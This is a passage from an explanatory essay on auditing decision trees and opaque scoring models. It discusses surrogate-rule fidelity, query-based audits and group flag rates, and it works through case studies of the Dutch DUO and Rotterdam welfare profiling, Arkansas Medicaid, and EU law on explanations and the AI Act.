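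For models trained to state their real reasons, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside the model. Other models gave no reasons, or confidently gave false ones based on facts that the hidden tree never used. For these, tools that trace how strongly the output depends on each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Ten decisions leave at least six of the 16 leaves in a depth-4 tree unseen, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same with up to 50 decisions.

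*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained for practical tasks such as spotting spam. It translates each model's internal activity into words, selects up to 16 of these words as yes/no features, and fits rules to the model's answers. The table gives the fidelity of two kinds of rule on new texts.

| Task | Always giving the commoner answer | Logical rule with up to five conditions | Weighted sum of 16 features |
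|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

These figures are high for such short rules, with an average of 88.8% for the weighted sums. But the rules matched the models' answers on only 66.2% of the 281 texts that the models had classified wrongly, so they would be least reliable on the cases that an auditor looking for mistakes needs to examine.

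The features are also less readable than they look. The word "amazing" in a rule, for example, refers to a pattern of activity inside the model, and on average the named word is in the text less than 10% of the time. As with the network that detects loops in handwritten digits, the features come from an opaque model.

Other researchers describe smaller parts of a language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when particular patterns of activity occur in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Attention heads are the parts that combine information from different places in a text. One pattern, for example, occurs when "then" follows an earlier "If".

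About 100 rules of this kind per pattern describe most of the patterns well, though they do worse in the later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish a pattern's strongest occurrences from cases where it was absent. Some patterns also need rules about words that suppress them, or about which of two words occurs more often. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers sampled 100 patterns from each. At 100 rules per pattern, that sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules, which would still not be enough to predict what the model writes next.

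*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that a language model's top next-word prediction often matches that of some simple rule based on which words followed similar phrases in the training data. However, the study picks the best-fitting rule separately for each passage by comparing the rules with the model's own prediction. Someone who didn't already have that prediction would not know which rule to use, so the rules can't stand in for the model.

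### Replacing the model with the tree

These fidelity problems all disappear if the office replaces the network with the tree, as VIPER's developers did with their controllers. Earlier overpayments never affect the two-test tree's decision on any possible claim, although they sometimes affected the network's. The office would no longer flag the 20,000 claims on which the two disagreed, and it can decide whether that change of policy is acceptable.

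A tree that replaces an opaque model is usually somewhat less accurate. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, replacing the network with the tree would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. But the trees that learned from the networks were more accurate than C4.5 trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on three. An office that wants a readable model may therefore get a more accurate one by training an opaque model first, copying it with a tree, and then discarding the opaque model.

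A tree can also be built from a language model. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) describes a method that prompts a language model for individual rules and uses statistics to arrange them into a tree, which then classifies cases without the language model. This may help when there are few past cases to learn from. The tree can inherit the language model's biases, and its rules may be wrong if the language model has little information about the subject. But the office can read and test every rule before it uses the tree, and no hidden model can override the rules afterwards.

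## What an auditor can and cannot learn from the rules

An auditor with a tree's full listing can find every rule that uses a protected trait such as age or sex, every case in which the tree would break a policy, and every input on which two versions of the tree disagree.

An auditor can get precise answers from the rules. In Marton's credit tree, two of the four rules test age. They cover 7,171,600 of the 16 million possible applicants, and every one of those applicants would get a different decision at some other age. The bank can't dispute that it uses age in this way, though the auditor may need a lawyer to say whether this is legal.

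### Auditing with test cases alone

Many auditors never see the rules and can only submit invented cases and record the answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much it helps if the model's owner also explains each answer. The paper's auditor tests whether a feature is sensitive, meaning that changing it alone changes at least one answer. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If one pair in 1,000 gets two different answers, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

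The natural explanation for a tree's decision is the path the case took through the tree. The auditor submits a case and checks whether the returned path includes the feature they are looking for. If it doesn't, the auditor changes one value tested on the path, so that the next case takes the other branch at that test, and checks again.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the benefits office's tree uses earlier overpayments. For a claim filed on time, the tree returns the path "on time". For the same claim filed late, with a changed address, it returns "late, address changed". When the auditor sets the address to unchanged, the path includes the overpayment test, so three queries are enough to show that the tree uses earlier overpayments.

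Showing that the tree ignores a feature, such as whether the claimant was born abroad, takes longer, because the auditor has to see all four paths. The auditor knows there are no more paths when the fractions of the input space they cover add up to 1. By then the auditor has rebuilt the full listing from outside. Yadav and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree.

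In their experiments, the auditor usually finished much sooner. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs.

| Data | Feature in question | Nodes in tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | Gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, depth 9 | Sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, depth 15 | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

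These trees all used the feature in question, so the auditor could stop at the first path that contained it. An auditor who wants to show that a model does not use sex would have to visit every leaf. The method also labels a feature as sensitive whenever the tree tests it, even if the feature never affects an answer, so the auditor should confirm each find with a pair of cases that get different answers.

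Other kinds of model can be easier to audit this way. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues need only one query if the owner returns the nearest input with the opposite answer. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights, so a feature that is the same in both has a weight of zero and can't affect any decision.

All this assumes the owner is honest. If the owner uses a different model to answer all the queries, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice. They suggest that the owner give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries, and they mention cryptographic proofs as possible future work.

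Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats that ability as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that results obtained this way, unlike those from the alternatives, are bound to match how the system behaves in practice.

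For trees, I would expect few auditors to give up the rules if they could have them, but the second argument still matters.

A printed list may be out of date, or may never have matched the tree in use. An auditor with access to both the list and the office's past decisions can run a few thousand randomly chosen past claims through the list and compare the results with those decisions, although this check would probably still miss a secret exception for one claimant.

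### From rules to a group's flag rate

Whether a feature is sensitive depends only on the model. Yadav and colleagues contrast this with demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group and so also depends on the people the model is used on. A list of rules doesn't include information about those people.

The rules do determine how to calculate a group's flag rate once the information is available. Everyone reaches exactly one leaf, so the rate is a sum over the leaves that flag:

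flag rate of a group = sum, over all "flag" leaves, of the share of the group that reaches the leaf

Suppose the benefits office serves two groups of claimants, A and B. In both groups, 20% file late and 10% have an earlier overpayment. But 40% of group A have changed address, compared with 10% of group B, perhaps because more of them rent. If the three features are independent within each group, the tree's two "flag" rules give these rates:

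| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Late, address changed | 20% × 40% = 8.0% | 20% × 10% = 2.0% |
| Late, same address, earlier overpayment | 20% × 60% × 10% = 1.2% | 20% × 90% × 10% = 1.8% |
| Flag rate | 9.2% | 3.8% |

The tree never tests which group a claimant belongs to, yet it flags members of group A about 2.4 times as often as members of the other group. The table also shows that the first rule produces a gap of 6 percentage points and the second narrows it slightly. If the office dropped the address test and flagged only late claims with an earlier overpayment, it would flag 2% of each group.

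Knowing how common each feature is in each group isn't enough to work out the group's flag rate, because real features are rarely independent. The tree flags 20% of group A if everyone who files late has also changed address, and nobody if no late filer has changed address or been overpaid. The same two extremes are possible for group B. The figures of 20%, 40% and 10% therefore fit any flag rate from 0 to 20%, and the auditor has to find out how many members of each group reach each leaf.

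With the full listing, the auditor needs only eight counts for two groups and four leaves. A statistics office that holds data on people's origins could match that data to the claims and return only the counts, without revealing anyone's origin to the auditor or the benefits office.

Even these counts don't show whether the flags are justified. Suppose each group has 10,000 claimants, so the tree flags 920 people in group A and 380 in group B, and a quarter of the flagged claims in each group turn out to contain an error. The flags are equally reliable for both groups, but the office has investigated 690 people in group A and 285 in group B whose claims contained no error. To compare the numbers of mistaken flags, the auditor needs the results of investigations. To learn what the tree misses, the office also has to investigate some claims that it didn't flag, preferably chosen at random.

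### A one-page profile that discriminated

The Dutch student-finance agency DUO had a model that was easier to read than most trees. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and between 2012 and 2023 DUO used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) print the whole scoring system in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Its three main features are the type of education, the student's age, and the distance to the parents' address.

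DUO gave each combination of age and distance a number of points. It added a correction based on registration records, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational training to 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". For example, a 23-year-old who lived three kilometres from their parents started with 55 points. With no correction, the score became 66 or 61 for a vocational student, both high risk, but stayed at 55 in higher professional education and fell to 44 at university.

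When the distance is known, the three features have 160 possible combinations, and every student fits exactly one. Leaving the correction aside, 80 of the combinations count as high risk, including 23 of the 40 for the lowest vocational level and 15 of the 40 for university. Anyone at DUO could have worked this out from the table. A search for protected traits would have found age, but nothing about where students or their parents were born.

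The first people known to have warned DUO about suspected ethnic profiling were outside the agency. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports at least three warnings, from two lawyers and a student, although DUO had earlier claimed that it never received any.

Auditors then needed outside data to confirm the suspicion. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. The figures were group totals rounded to the nearest ten, so nobody had to release an individual student's origin.

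Holstege and colleagues used the figures to check a tool meant for audits where no such data exist. The tool sorts people into clusters with different flag rates, without any information about their origin. For 2014, it found three clusters among 214,599 students:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
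| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students living close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

These figures allow a rough version of the group calculation. If students in the same cluster were equally likely to get a high rating whatever their origin, DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because each cluster mixes many combinations.

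The tool adds little when the rules are already known. It clustered students by the same three features that DUO used, so it could only show again which combinations got high scores, this time taking the number of students into account. The link to migration background came from Statistics Netherlands. The clusters would be more informative for an opaque model, which has no table to read. Holstege and colleagues present them as a starting point for human experts, who still have to decide whether a difference amounts to unlawful discrimination.

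Part of the problem lay outside the scoring table. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, a report by the accounting firm PwC found that it was known as early as 2010 that, when choosing students for home visits, DUO staff mainly picked vocational students with names that didn't sound Dutch. No one re-examined the profile in response, and DUO did not evaluate it for years afterwards. The table also doesn't explain why vocational students should have a higher factor. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes the design process as prone to prejudice and concludes that the profiling was racial discrimination.

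The education minister withdrew the profile and had DUO choose students at random. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam used a much less readable model to look for welfare fraud. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk score and each year investigated an average of about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model was a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with up to nine tests. It used 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

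The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material from Rotterdam. The city handed over the source code, the list of features and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally included real records in the code behind some charts.

Some problems were visible from the names of the features. About 20 features concerned language, and Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already identified fluency in Dutch as one that could lead to unwanted discrimination. But the names don't show how much each feature matters. With up to ten leaves per tree, there are as many as 10^500 combinations of leaves. So even though the reporters had the complete model, they had to run it on data to test it.

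They compared scores in two ways for each feature. First they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The second comparison isolates the effect of the feature itself, which an auditor could read from the rules if the model were a single tree.

The two comparisons can give quite different results:

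- Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data as a whole. When the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the effect came from other features that parents tend to share.
- Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. When only gender changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02, and women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.
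- In artificial data designed to resemble the real records, men were slightly more likely to be flagged than women, although being a woman still raised a person's score.

In the artificial data, an auditor who looked only at group rates would have missed that the model penalised women for being women. Examining only the effect of parenthood would also have left out most of what happened to parents.

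Language had a large effect either way. People were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Many records also had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and people with this code were over-represented among high scorers. An auditor could not have learned what that code meant even from a perfect listing of the model's behaviour.

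The training data was another reason for doubt. Age was by far the most important feature, and young people got higher scores, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The reporters could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because they did not have the results of the fraud investigations. Their sample was also unusual, since about half of the people in it had broken a rule, often unintentionally, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city chose at random to investigate.

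Government-backed auditors found fault with the model before the reporters did. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Rotterdam paused it in 2021, after the auditors found that some of its data could bias its results and that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The city's code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city says that similar internal checks later found bias that it could not remove. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own fraud model for bias.

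### Arkansas and rules that people could not contest

In Arkansas, people first had to fight for a say over the rules. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the state replaced nurses' judgement in 2016 with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Many had their care cut. The AI Incident Database records reports that the algorithm contained errors and that small changes in its inputs could greatly change the result.

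An auditor with a full listing can easily find jumps of that kind by looking for neighbouring regions, separated by a single threshold, whose answers are far apart. Whether a jump is a mistake depends on what the variable at that threshold measures.

The affected people sued, and in February 2017 a judge ordered the state not to reduce the plaintiffs' hours under the system, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. In May 2018, another ruling barred the state from using the formula. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that this was because the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting the rules. The ruling therefore did not depend on whether the formula gave the right number of hours.

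The legal scholar Danielle Citron calls what such people need "technological due process." University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* explains that this means both understanding an automated system and having a meaningful way to challenge it. Publishing a list of rules helps people understand the system, but it does little to help them challenge it unless someone has the power to correct a decision.

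### What the law requires people to be told

European law now gives some guidance on what counts as an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the case, C-203/22, went to the EU's highest court.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. Simply handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither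 concise nor easy to understand.

A full listing with hundreds of rules would therefore probably not satisfy the ruling on its own. But an office can use it to write a good explanation. For example, the office could tell a claimant whose late claim was flagged which facts were enough to trigger the flag, and the smallest change that would have avoided it. Explaining a decision with a stand-in tree is also risky under the ruling, because the original model may not have applied the stand-in's principles to the person asking, even if the two agree on 98% of cases.

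Companies sometimes object that their rules are trade secrets. The court decided that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* says the company must explain its algorithm but doesn't have to disclose it. A bank could therefore end up showing its full listing to a regulator and sending the customer a short letter.

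In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A full listing of a decision tree's rules wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't single out the reasons for one refusal.

Reading out the path wouldn't always be enough either. Suppose a 24-year-old with an existing loan and a balance of 5,000 applies to the bank that uses Marton's tree. The path has one condition, the existing loan, so a letter based on it would give only that reason. But if the applicant paid off the loan, they would still be refused because of the balance, and if they fixed that too, because of their age. Each of the three facts is enough for a refusal, so all three would have to change before the applicant got credit. The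 bank can work this out from its four rules in a minute.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties, but many do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

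One of the postponed requirements is to give organisations that use a high-risk system enough information to interpret its output. For a small tree, a full listing of its behaviour would provide much of this information, but the organisation would also need to know how accurate the tree is and which cases it suits. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned detailed standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns how providers manage quality.

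Under Article 86 of the Act, someone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev) notes that this right covers decisions in which a human was involved, while the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated ones. If a caseworker made the final decision, a list of the tree's rules would be only part of the explanation.

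It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, does not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. But it postpones until December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk.

The Act may not cover every rule list, because its recitals exclude systems based only on rules that people wrote. A points table that officials drew up could fall outside the Act, while an identical table that a program learned from past cases would probably fall within it. Both would still be subject to discrimination law.

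Under EU discrimination law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An auditor can't apply this test from the rules alone, because the disadvantage depends on who the rules are applied to. Holstege and colleagues note that organisations often lack the data to measure this disadvantage because the GDPR restricts collecting information such as ethnicity.

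The 2026 amendment relaxes this restriction. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a new Article 4a lets the providers and users of any AI system process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. For systems that are not high-risk, the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias. A benefits office with such a system could therefore publish all its rules and still choose not to count how many people from each group the rules flag, even where the law permits it.
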